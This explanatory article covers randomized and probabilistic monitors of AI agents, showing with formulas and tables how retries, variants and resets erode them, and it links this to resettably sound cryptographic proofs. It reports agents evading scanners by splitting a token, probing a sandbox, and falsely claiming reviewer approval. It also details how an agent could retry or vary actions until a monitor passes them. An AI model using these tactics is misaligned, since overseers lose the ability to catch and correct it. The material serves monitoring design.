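# Randomized monitors facing AI agents that can retry or reset interactions

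## What are randomized monitors, and what does it mean for an AI agent to retry or reset?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. Ordinary software, called the scaffold, carries out each action and reports the result to the model, which then chooses the next one. A coding agent may repeat this loop dozens of times while fixing a bug. Most of its actions are harmless, but some could delete data, leak a password or switch off a security setting. The cause may be a mistake, a hostile instruction on a web page, or an aim that nobody meant the model to have.

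A monitor is a person, program or model that examines an agent's actions and can block, flag or report them. Some monitors decide whether to allow a command before it runs. Others work offline, reviewing actions after they happen. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes the usual arrangement inside frontier AI companies, in which a separate model reads transcripts of the agents' work and human reviewers look at what it flags. An offline monitor cannot stop the action it catches, so its usefulness depends on what people do afterwards.

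A monitor is randomized when what it catches depends partly on chance. It can do well against an agent that gets one attempt but much worse against one that can retry.

### Why overseers leave part of the checking to chance

The simplest reason to check only a sample of what agents do is that checking everything is expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. Storing every model call, reasoning step and tool use soon becomes impractical. Checking outputs in real time takes computing power, and one set of classifiers at the AI company Anthropic added over 20% to the cost of running a model. Each alert then needs a person who can tell a defensible judgment from a bad one, and security teams, who have dealt with automated alerts for years, report burnout among 71% of their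 staff. Network engineers also had too much data to handle and turned to sampling, for instance by logging one packet in every 1,000.

AI companies sample too, at very different rates. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta ran classifiers for agent misbehavior on 10% of a coding assistant's daily traffic, about 8,000 runs, to measure how common various faults were. A 10% sample is ample for that, but it may not be enough when the sample is also the main chance of catching something rare and serious. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's own report, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened on a surface sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an expansion of offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent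 use.

An overseer can sometimes check everything with little overhead, so saving compute is not enough reason on its own to sample. Srikumar and Nguyen also report that Anthropic cut the overhead of its classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and saving the more intensive analysis for what the light check flagged. But an agent can plan around a light check that applies the same rule every time.

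Suppose a customs officer has time to open one crate in ten. If the officer always opens the first crate, a smuggler can safely use any of the other nine. If the officer picks at random, every crate carries the same one-in-ten risk, even if the smuggler knows the procedure. Game theorists call these contests inspection games. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) stress that inspectors have limited resources and must use them strategically, and they show that an inspector can sensibly act as a leader who announces a strategy and commits to it. The announcement reveals how often the inspector checks but not which items will be checked. This matters for GovAI's recommendation that companies publish the fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment. Publishing a uniform rate is fairly safe, but publishing a list of rates by deployment is less so because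 it also shows where the least checking happens.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that tried again after a scanner blocked it. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the server that held them, and the scanner had spotted an authentication token in its command. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and rejoined them while the program ran, so that the complete token never appeared in one piece. OpenAI concluded that a model of this kind "can learn the blind spots of an approval system". A full review of the session would have caught this easily, because the model wrote in its comments to the user and in its reasoning that it was getting around the scanner. A random review of one session in ten would have had a 90% chance of skipping the session, but splitting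 the token could not have raised that chance.

### Chance in the draw, chance in the verdict

A spot-check fully examines a randomly chosen share of actions and skips the rest. The audit rate is the probability that a given action is examined. A probabilistic monitor examines every action, but its verdict on the same action can differ from run to run.

The second kind of randomness can be unintentional. Language models pick their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, a model should always pick the most likely word and so repeat itself exactly, but in practice it does not. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models judge pairs of answers ten times at temperature zero, with the model version held constant. The most stable judge changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, and the least stable changed up to 9.7%.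 Ayyagari suspects rounding differences in the shared servers that run the models, though the experiments did not isolate a cause. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports a similar range for frontier models, 2 to 9%.

These averages hide large differences between questions. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models, 50 times per question and at the default temperature, which of two good answers was better. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority, and some of that reflects a bias toward whichever answer came first, since the order changed between trials. But a judge gave the same verdict every time on roughly three questions in ten, and on one question a judge's rate reached 56%. Ayyagari's main judge had a flip rate of about 5% overall and about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. All of these models were judging quality, and a flip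 rate is not a miss rate (the probability that a monitor lets a given bad action through). If monitors for dangerous actions behave the same way, though, they will refuse a plainly destructive command every time, while their verdict on a borderline one will be close to a coin toss.

The same unevenness makes a published miss rate hard to interpret. OpenAI has a model that reviews its coding agent's riskier requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that this reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible, so it missed about one in ten. A monitor with a one-in-ten chance of missing each bad action would produce that figure, but so would one that always misses the same tenth of bad actions and always catches the rest. A single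 pass through the test can't distinguish the two, but if an agent resubmits a refused action unchanged, only the first monitor might let it through.

The running example from here on uses two simplified monitors, each watching an agent that may attempt a bad action. The probabilistic monitor examines every action and has a 10% chance of missing a bad one, drawn independently at each examination. The spot-check has a 10% chance of examining any given action, also drawn independently each time, and always recognizes a bad action when it examines one. If a hundred agents each make one bad attempt, the probabilistic monitor catches about 90 of them and the spot-check about 10. The spot-check's 10% is an audit rate, so its miss rate is 90%.

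Real systems often combine random audits with examinations that can miss bad actions. If a monitor audits each action with probability *a* and misses a bad action it examines with probability *m*, its chance of catching a single bad action is *a*(1 − *m*). If *a* and *m* are both 10%, that chance is 9%.

### Trying again, choosing among tries, going back

A retry is another attempt after a refusal, with the earlier attempt still in the transcript. For example, a coding agent might ask to run a command that downloads and executes a script. If the monitor refuses, the agent can ask again, perhaps with a changed command or a better justification.

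Resampling means drawing several versions of an action and submitting or keeping only one. An agent fixing a bug might write eight versions of the fix, run the tests on each, and submit the best. If the monitor examines only the submitted version, the other seven go unchecked. If whoever chooses can see the monitor's verdicts on all eight, they may pick a version because it passed the monitor.

A reset returns one party in an interaction to an earlier state, without any memory of what has happened since. Agents usually work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Google Cloud's *Manage snapshots* explains how a developer can save a sandbox, including its files, installed libraries and memory state, and restore it in seconds. The developer can also start several sandboxes from one snapshot to explore different paths, which is resampling through resets.

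The effect of a reset depends heavily on whether the agent, the monitor or both return to an earlier state. In Claude Code, a coding agent, Anthropic gives the user a menu that restores the code, the conversation or both. The conversation holds most of what the agent remembers. A related feature, described in Anthropic's *File checkpointing*, restores files but leaves the conversation intact, so the agent still knows about an attempt that is no longer on the disk. If the monitor keeps its log or its count of refusals inside the sandbox, restoring the snapshot erases the monitor's record of an attempt the agent still remembers, which is the worst arrangement for an overseer. Claude Code's rewind also does not reverse file changes made by shell commands, and restoring a disk cannot retrieve a file already sent over the internet.

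Second attempts can come from the scaffold, the user, a developer's program or the training process, as well as from the agent. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), the scaffold repeated certain failed operations at most twice, after waits of one and two seconds, and the model decided what to do only after those retries ended. A user who dislikes a result can rewind and ask again. A developer can write a program that rewinds the files whenever some validation fails. If that validation is a monitor's verdict and the program then runs the agent again, the program is searching for an attempt that gets through, whatever the agent intends. Reinforcement learning does something similar on a large scale. A training loop has the model attempt the same task many times from the same starting point and strengthens whatever scored well.

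Most retries are innocent, and agents often need them to succeed. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs by coding agents built on seven models, most of them from 2025, and found that 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Agents also retry to no purpose. In 15% of the failed runs, the agent mostly repeated the same approach after the point where the researchers saw no further chance of recovery, and Nanda and colleagues found loops in about 5% of the runs they sampled at Meta. Even after an outright refusal, the agent's next step is usually acceptable. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer refused 7 of 720 requests, and the agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

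The remainder is small. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe monitor evasion in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions, including agents that falsely claimed a review agent's approval. A monitor that treated any second attempt as an attack would therefore have a very high false-alarm rate, meaning the probability that it flags a given harmless action. Motive doesn't cleanly separate attacks from harmless retries either. OpenAI's long-running model once spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox so that it could post its results on a public site, which the benchmark's instructions called for but its user's did not. It seems to have been trying only to finish the task. Repeated attempts of this kind are as effective against a random check as malicious ones.

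### Three questions that sort the cases

How much a second attempt reduces protection depends on whether a catch stays on record, whether the monitor's random choices (its coins) are new for each attempt or stay fixed, and whether the agent learns the verdict.

If a monitor catches an agent and the catch stays on record, it can end the run or bring in a person, so every further attempt carries a risk. If a refusal has no further consequence, the agent loses only time by trying again. The record has to be somewhere people will look, because a flag that a filter discards protects no better than one that a reset erases. GovAI points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how many of the flagged transcripts reach a human reviewer, and later filters can discard some of them.

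A monitor's coins, meaning its random draws, are fresh if it draws them anew each time and fixed if it reuses them. A spot-check with fresh coins makes a new random choice whenever the agent repeats an action. With fixed coins, the same action always gets the same treatment, so an exact repeat is pointless, but an action missed because of an unlucky draw will be missed every time. Model-based monitors tend to have some of each, since differences in server arithmetic can change the verdict on a close call, while a blind spot from training persists across retries.

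A monitor that blocks commands necessarily reveals its verdict, because the command either runs or does not. Some monitors also give the agent their reasons for a refusal. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues tested, describes this behavior. The reasons help an honest agent find a safer approach, but they could also help a dishonest agent disguise its next attempt. An offline monitor can withhold its verdicts, so that the agent cannot tell which of its attempts went unnoticed, or whether they were examined at all.

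The conditions under which an agent retries can matter more than a monitor's miss rate. Suppose the probabilistic monitor in the running example draws new randomness for each attempt, refusals leave no trace, and the agent sees each verdict. The agent can then retry until the monitor approves. The spot-check catches far less on any one attempt, but if it works silently and a single catch permanently ends the agent's access, each retry adds to the risk of losing it.

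## How quickly does a random check weaken as attempts add up?

Suppose the probabilistic monitor draws fresh coins for every attempt, and write *q* for its miss rate. It refuses any one attempt with probability 1 − *q*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that one verdict carries no information about the next, it refuses all *k* of them with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ. The agent therefore gets at least one through with probability

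1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

At the running example's 10% miss rate, the chance that the check misses at least one attempt is 41% after five attempts, 65% after ten and 90% after 22. The early retries add the most risk. While *k* × *q* is small, the total stays close to it, so a second attempt adds nearly as much risk as the first.

Suppose the spot-check has an audit rate of *p*, and every catch stays on record and ends the agent's access. The agent survives *k* violations only if none of them is audited, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At an audit rate of 10%, the agent has a 35% chance of surviving ten violations and about a 1% chance of surviving 44.

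Both calculations multiply 0.9 by itself. The result is the chance that the monitor has blocked every attempt in the first, and the chance that the agent has not yet been caught in the second. Repetition helps the agent when a refusal has no lasting consequence, and helps the overseer when a catch does. If these conditions were swapped so that the probabilistic monitor's first refusal ended the run, an agent that needs one bad action to go through would succeed 10% of the time, however many retries it had planned. If the spot-check's catches had no lasting consequence, the agent would get through 90% of the time with one attempt and 99% with two.

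Even with lasting records, a low audit rate is a poor defense against harm that takes a single step. At a 10% rate, an agent commits nine violations on average before one is caught. That may be soon enough to stop an agent from copying a customer database one record at a time, but not to stop one from deleting it. At 0.2%, the sampling rate on the surface where Anthropic's cyber incidents happened, there is a 98% chance that none of ten violations would be examined. An agent would have to commit about 350 violations before it was more likely than not to be caught.

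These formulas count attempts but not the steps each one uses, and when steps are limited, starting over can lower an agent's chance of success. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) analyzes an agent that has a fixed number of steps and abandons each attempt at some cutoff. Shorter attempts leave room for more of them, but each has less time to succeed, and no cutoff beats a single uninterrupted attempt on every kind of task. In the paper's tests on 19 software issues, restarting one model partway seemed to raise its success rate by 2.29 points, though that gain depended on one failed run, while a second model's rate fell by 42.29 points. Each of those issues takes many steps, but a step limit hardly restricts *k* for actions such as resubmitting a refused shell command, which takes one step.

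### Misses that repeat

If a monitor always misses the same bad actions, its verdicts on repeated attempts are not independent. Suppose an agent resubmits one bad action unchanged ten times. A probabilistic monitor that misses each attempt with probability 10% lets the action through at least once with probability 65%. For a monitor that always misses the same tenth of bad actions, the probability stays at 10%, because every attempt gets the same verdict as the first.

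Most monitors probably fall somewhere between. To describe them, let *q* differ from action to action, following a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape, and its average is α/(α + β). Averaging (1 − *q*)ᵏ over this distribution gives the probability that the monitor refuses all *k* attempts at a randomly chosen bad action:

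β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + *k* − 1)/(α + β + *k* − 1).

When α is 1 and β is 9, the formula simplifies to 9/(9 + *k*). As both parameters shrink in a fixed ratio, the monitor gets closer to always catching some actions and always missing others. The correlation between two verdicts on the same action is 1/(α + β + 1). The table shows the chance that at least one attempt passes for four monitors with the same average miss rate.

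| Attempts at one action | Misses every bad action 10% of the time | Beta, α = 1, β = 9 | Beta, α = 0.1, β = 0.9 | Always misses the same tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 36% | 21% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 53% | 26% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 92% | 41% | 10% |
| Attempts needed to reach 90% | 22 | 81 | about 5 billion | never |
| Correlation between verdicts | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 1 |

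The middle columns grow slowly because each refusal is evidence that the monitor recognizes this particular action. Ten refusals cut the expected chance of passing on the next attempt from 10% to 5% with α = 1 and β = 9, and to under 1% with the smaller parameters. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) derives the same effect for repeated security assessments, showing that putting the average chance into the simple formula overstates what repetition achieves. It also distinguishes a true ceiling, which exists only when some items have exactly zero chance of success, from a practical one, where the chance is positive but so small that success usually takes many attempts.

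All of this favors the overseer as long as the agent keeps submitting the same thing, which it usually doesn't have to do. An agent whose download command is refused can fetch the script with a different tool, write it out by hand, or hide it in a test file. Suppose each variant is a new draw from the monitor's range of miss rates. Past refusals then don't help predict the next verdict, and the chance of getting at least one variant through in ten tries goes back to 65% for all four monitors in the table, including the last, which is deterministic. Freezing a monitor's random choices stops the agent from succeeding through exact repeats, but it doesn't protect against new variants.

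Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, prove a more general result about honest problem solving. Their model has a pool of problems of unknown difficulty and a limited number of attempts. In this model, moving to a new problem after every failure solves more problems than retrying each one until it is solved, whatever the distribution of difficulty. The same reasoning applies to an agent with many routes to one forbidden goal, since a failure suggests that the route is hard.

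Real variants resemble each other, which should keep the agent below 65%. But an agent that learns from refused attempts can exceed 65% by steering toward whatever the monitor tends to miss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against converting single-attempt results into multi-attempt ones, because near-duplicates, independent variations and adaptive attacks each produce a different curve. It recommends that testers fix the number of attempts in advance and publish per-attempt success, cumulative success and a measure of how much the attempts differed.

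### How much real verdicts and results vary

Researchers have measured this in language-model judges, the closest thing to monitors tested so far. Ayyagari splits the judges' instability into the share of items on which a judge's verdict ever changes between runs and how often two runs disagree on those items. In a pilot, one judge's verdict changed on about 21% of items and another's on only 7.5%. On those items, two runs disagreed about a third of the time for the first judge and 38% of the time for the second.

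If a monitor can only approve or refuse, and two runs on the same borderline action disagree 40% of the time, then it gives its rarer verdict on about 28% of runs. When the action is bad and the rarer verdict is approval, the monitor will approve at least one of ten attempts 96% of the time.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a specialized grading model called Jev graded the same answers five times. In one set, 2.9% of its verdicts changed at least once, all on cases where its average probability was between 40% and 60%. Luna, a language-model judge, was less consistent, giving the same verdict both times on 71 of 82 cases. If monitors work the same way, an overseer who can see their scores can also tell which refusals an agent could benefit from retrying.

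A monitor can give consistent verdicts that are wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. Two of the models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were almost perfectly consistent but strongly biased toward answers in a particular position. Such a model would score well on a test that only reran the monitor on identical input, but an agent that reordered its request might immediately get a different answer.

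There is much more evidence on repeated attempts by models than on repeated verdicts about them. In 2024, Brown and colleagues gave models many tries at mathematics problems, and Hughes and colleagues tried many times to jailbreak models, or get them to drop their safeguards. In both cases the average success rate climbed toward 100% far more slowly than the formula for independent attempts would suggest. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) matched similar curves by assuming that failure rates follow a Beta distribution.

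Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, then checked individual items: 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. On each one, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially, in line with (1 − *q*)ᵏ. The average failure rate fell more slowly because a few items had very low chances of success, and these account for most of the remaining failures once attempts have succeeded on the easier items. If the density of success rates near zero is proportional to *q* raised to the power *b* − 1, the average failure rate eventually falls in proportion to *k* raised to the power −*b*. For a Beta distribution, *b* equals α, which is why it takes billions of attempts in the column with α = 0.1. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no such hard prompts. The attackers broke it on every prompt within the attempts allowed, and its average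 failure rate fell faster than any power law.

Newer models show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. A strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The simple formula, which assumes each attempt has the same independent 4.7% chance of success, predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is close, and 99% for a hundred, which is much too high.

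The setting matters at least as much as the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, attacks on the later Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with added safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99% within 24 attempts.

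Two models can have the same average but behave very differently over repeated runs, as the monitors in the table do. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each passed 29% of tasks on a single run. When each task was run eight times, GLM-5.2 passed all eight runs on 16% of tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on practically none. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of tasks on a single run, 87% at least once in eight runs, and 44% all eight times. If it had the same 69% chance of passing every task, independently on each run, it would have passed nearly all tasks at least once and only 5% all eight times.

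*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measured both kinds of repetition in ten coding models, which worked through 280 chains of twenty different requests each. A constant failure rate per request predicts, to within three percentage points, the share of chains each model completed faultlessly on its first attempt, so failures across different requests compound much as the simple formula says. The models completed between 27.5% and 55.7% of chains faultlessly on the first attempt, and between 46% and 78% in at least one of eight attempts. If repeated attempts at the same chain had been independent, even the weakest model would have exceeded 90% over eight attempts. These are coding failures rather than a monitor's misses, but if misses behave similarly, an agent that attempts twenty different bad actions has a better chance of getting one past the monitor than an agent that attempts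 the same bad action twenty times.

Most benchmarks score a model on a single try, but a monitor facing retries has to be right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. They built the questions from ones that at least one model had already failed. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 85.8%.

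Compounding alone can produce a gap of about this size, since four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right are all right 89% of the time. But the errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of them, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. If a monitor had a weak area like that, neither retrying the check nor reasoning longer about it would help much.

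### False alarms add up too

A monitor that examines a long run also has many chances to flag something harmless. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies the same formula to this problem. A false-alarm rate of 5% per check becomes 23% over five independent checks, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. If the checks are not independent, the total over ten could be as low as 5%, if the same few tasks set off every check, or as high as 50%, if no task set off more than one.

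To keep the total false-alarm rate at 5% over ten independent checks, the overseer would need a rate of about 0.5% on each. A threshold that strict will usually miss more bad actions, which raises the *q* that the agent can exploit.

Lasting records make repeated attempts work in the overseer's favor, but they also make false alarms more harmful. If any flag ends the run, a monitor that checks every action with a 5% false-alarm rate would stop about 90% of harmless agents within 44 actions. A spot-check that audits 10% of actions with the same false-alarm rate would stop about 20% of them. An overseer who wants a single catch to have severe consequences therefore has a reason to check fewer actions more carefully, apart from the resources that checking takes.

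Gao recommends setting the alarm threshold by whole tasks instead of single checks, because people deal with false alarms task by task. Certifying a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless tasks, and ten checks within one task do not count as ten tasks. Even then, the threshold may not carry over to new cases. In Gao's ten-attempt study on the AgentDojo benchmark, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20%.

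### What more votes and more monitors can restore

The easiest way to add votes is to run the same monitor several times on each action and follow the majority. This reduces randomness by favoring whichever decision the monitor makes more often. If it refuses a borderline bad action on 60% of runs, a majority of eleven runs refuses it about 75% of the time, and with enough runs the majority refuses it almost always. If the monitor instead approves the action on 60% of runs, voting makes approval more likely.

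Yagubyan found that a judge needs an average of eleven votes to match its own fifty-vote verdict 95% of the time, and fifteen on the less stable questions. That may be good enough for a leaderboard, but a 5% chance of a different verdict on each attempt becomes about a 40% chance of at least one over ten attempts.

Requiring every run to approve an action makes it much harder for the agent to get one through. An action with a 40% chance of passing one run would pass eleven in a row about once in 24,000 attempts. But a harmless action with a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged on each run would be rejected by at least one of the eleven runs 43% of the time.

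A second, different monitor can catch bad actions that the first misses by chance, and also those the first misses consistently, provided the two have different blind spots. If two monitors each miss 10% of bad actions independently, and either can refuse, both miss the same action 1% of the time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how far real models fall short of that independence in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI judge the same pairs of answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using different providers barely helped, since errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different companies as between models from Google alone.

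For two monitors with the same miss rate *q* and an error correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss is *q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*). If monitors for dangerous actions had a correlation of 0.56, adding a second monitor would cut the miss rate from 10% to 6%, compared with 1% if their errors were uncorrelated. The next table shows results for several arrangements over ten different actions, assuming that each monitor has a 10% miss rate, a 5% false-alarm rate, and the same correlation for both kinds of error.

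| Arrangement | Misses one bad action | Lets at least one of ten bad actions through | Flags at least one of ten harmless actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 65% | 40% |
| Two independent monitors, either can refuse | 1% | 10% | 64% |
| Two monitors with correlation 0.56, either can refuse | 6% | 46% | 52% |
| Three independent monitors, majority decides | 2.8% | 25% | 7% |

Of these arrangements, only the majority vote reduces both kinds of error, but it depends on models making independent errors, which current models don't seem to do. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent judges of the same quality.

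With *n* judges and an average error correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similarly correlated judges could never raise that figure above 2.6. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the right answers.

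All nine models were wrong on 51 of the questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. This is the most troubling result for an overseer worried about retries, because an agent that found an action all nine misjudge could get it past the whole panel, and rerunning the panel would not help much.

Less capable models may be useful here because they make different errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six frontier models doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three frontier models from different companies.

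When either of two monitors can block an action, a weak monitor can't outvote a strong one, as weak judges can in a majority vote. Suppose the first monitor misses 10% of bad actions and the second misses 30%, but their errors have a correlation of only 0.07. Together they miss 4%, compared with 6% for two monitors that each miss 10% and have a correlation of 0.56. Over ten different bad actions, the mismatched pair has a 33% chance of letting at least one through, compared with 46% for the matched pair. The weaker monitor would probably raise more false alarms, and under this rule each one blocks the agent.

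## What does cryptography prove about a checker that can be reset?

The formulas for repeated attempts calculate how much gets past a monitor with a known miss rate. Cryptographers usually design the checker themselves instead, allow an attacker any strategy within stated limits, and prove an upper bound on the attacker's chance of success. Since 2001, they have had such proofs for checkers that an attacker can reset to an earlier state.

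### Proving a claim by answering questions

In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true by answering the verifier's questions. The prover corresponds to the agent and the verifier to the monitor. The verifier has limited computing power but can make random choices, while the prover may be much more powerful and may lie. The probability that the verifier accepts a false claim is called the soundness error. It is the counterpart of a monitor's miss rate but is stricter, because it has to hold for every false claim and every cheating strategy, whereas a published miss rate is an average over a set of test cases.

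Some interactive proofs are spot-checks. Suppose a prover claims to have colored the points of a network in three colors so that no two linked points match. The prover first commits to the coloring, as if sealing each point's color in an envelope that the verifier can't open and the prover can't alter. The verifier picks one link at random, and the prover opens the two envelopes at its ends. *Fiat-Shamir via List-Recoverable Codes* points out that if the coloring is wrong at a single link, the verifier finds the fault with probability 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of links. In a network with 1,000 links, one check misses the fault 99.9% of the time. Repeating the check with a new random choice each time reduces the chance of missing it to about 1% after 4,600 rounds and to 2⁻⁸⁰, a typical cryptographic target, after about 55,000.

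The verifier needs coins because, if it chose its questions by a fixed rule, the prover could work them all out in advance and write down the whole conversation for the verifier to read. Such a verifier could check only claims in NP, the class of claims with a written proof that a computer can check quickly. As Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner recount in *Interactive Oracle Proofs*, Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs with coins cover exactly PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

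### A reset against a one-bit challenge

Much of this depends on the prover not knowing the verifier's coin tosses. For example, suppose a prover claims that two networks, A and B, are the same network with the points relabeled. It shuffles the labels of one of them and sends the result, C, as a commitment that it can't change afterwards. The verifier then tosses a coin to choose A or B, and the prover has to supply the relabeling that turns the chosen network into C.

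If A and B are the same, an honest prover can answer either question. If they differ, C can match only one of them, so a cheating prover fails at least half the time. With fresh coin flips each round, its chance of passing twenty rounds is about one in a million.

Suppose the prover can reset the verifier, and the verifier reuses its coins. The prover makes C from A, and the verifier asks about B. The prover can't answer, so it resets the verifier and makes C from B. The verifier's coin comes up the same way, so the verifier asks about B again and the prover passes. The prover needs one reset for each wrong guess, so over twenty rounds it needs about ten on average and at most twenty. In a protocol where the prover sends all twenty networks at once and the verifier replies with all twenty questions, one reset is enough.

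This is possible because the verifier's coins are fixed and it keeps no memory of the failed session. What the prover learned before the reset is therefore still true afterwards, and the verifier does not permanently reject the prover for its first wrong answer. A customs officer who opens one random crate in ten would have the same problem if a smuggler could watch the inspection, go back to before it began, and move the contraband to a different crate.

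Smart cards gave cryptographers a practical reason to worry about resets. Chung, Ostrovsky and colleagues explain in *Simultaneous Resettability from One-Way Functions* that these cards have no power supply of their own and no rewritable memory that survives a loss of power. Anyone holding a card can therefore reset it by disconnecting it from the reader.

### What it takes to survive resets

*Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) defines what it means for a protocol to be secure against a prover that can reset the verifier. The verifier has a number of random tapes, each a string of coin tosses drawn once and never changed. The cheating prover picks a claim and a tape, runs a complete session, and then picks again, choosing each new claim based on everything it has seen so far. The verifier keeps no memory of earlier sessions. A protocol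 is resettably sound if the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim in any of these sessions is negligible. A prover that answers honestly about a true claim must also still succeed, even during an attack.

The number of sessions allowed and the meaning of "negligible" both depend on a security parameter *n*, which designers can raise to make the protocol stronger. The prover may run any number of sessions that grows as a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰. As *n* grows, a negligible probability eventually falls below 1 divided by any such polynomial. Designers can therefore make the total risk over any polynomial number of attempts as small as they like by choosing a large enough *n*.

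This definition only lets the prover restart sessions from the beginning, but that is enough to return to any point in a session. The prover repeats its earlier messages, gets the same replies, and tries something new when it reaches the chosen point. Running several sessions at once gives the prover no advantage, because it can imitate any interleaved attack by running sessions one at a time.

Barak and colleagues distinguish proofs, which must hold against a prover with unlimited computing power, from arguments, which only have to hold against a prover with a realistic amount. They found that resettably sound proofs exist only for claims in NP/poly, the class NP extended by giving the verifier a fixed advice string of moderate size for each length of claim. Interactive proofs without resets reach all of PSPACE, so if PSPACE is as large as theorists believe, resets remove most of what the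 verifier gains from randomness.

A verifier's random tape holds a finite number of coin tosses, while the prover can run any number of sessions. Each reply from the verifier rules out some of the tapes it might be using. Barak and colleagues call a record of past sessions critical when the prover can't run a next session that is guaranteed to rule out at least 1% of the remaining tapes. Until the record becomes critical, the prover can rule out at least 1% of them in every session. A tape of 128 coin tosses has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and that number can shrink by 1% only about 8,800 times before a single value is left. In general, the prover needs at most about 69 sessions per coin toss to reach a critical record.

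Once the record is critical, a prover with unlimited computing power can pick any tape that fits it and use that tape to predict nearly everything the verifier will do next. The verifier is then close to a deterministic one, whose whole conversation the prover could write down in advance, and this puts the claim in NP. The "/poly" refers to the critical record, which serves as the advice string. If the proof must also be zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing except that the claim is true, the limit tightens to P/poly, the problems that a verifier with suitable advice could solve without a prover.

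Allowing resets does not weaken the checking of claims in NP. The prover supplies a written certificate, and the verifier checks it by a fixed rule. Resetting the verifier doesn't help the prover because the rule uses no random coins that the prover could discover. Similarly, if an AI agent submits code with a formal proof that the code has some security property, a correct proof checker gives the right answer no matter how many times the agent tries.

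### Making each challenge depend on the conversation

An AI agent has limited computing power, so arguments are the more relevant case, and for these Barak and colleagues could fix the problem with a pseudorandom function. This keyed function always gives the same output for the same input, but its outputs look random to anyone without the key.

The verifier draws one secret key at the start and keeps it through every reset. Whenever it needs a challenge, it applies the function to the entire conversation so far, including the prover's latest message, and sends the output. If the prover resets the verifier and repeats itself exactly, it gets the same challenge, but if it changes anything, it gets a new challenge with no visible connection to the old one.

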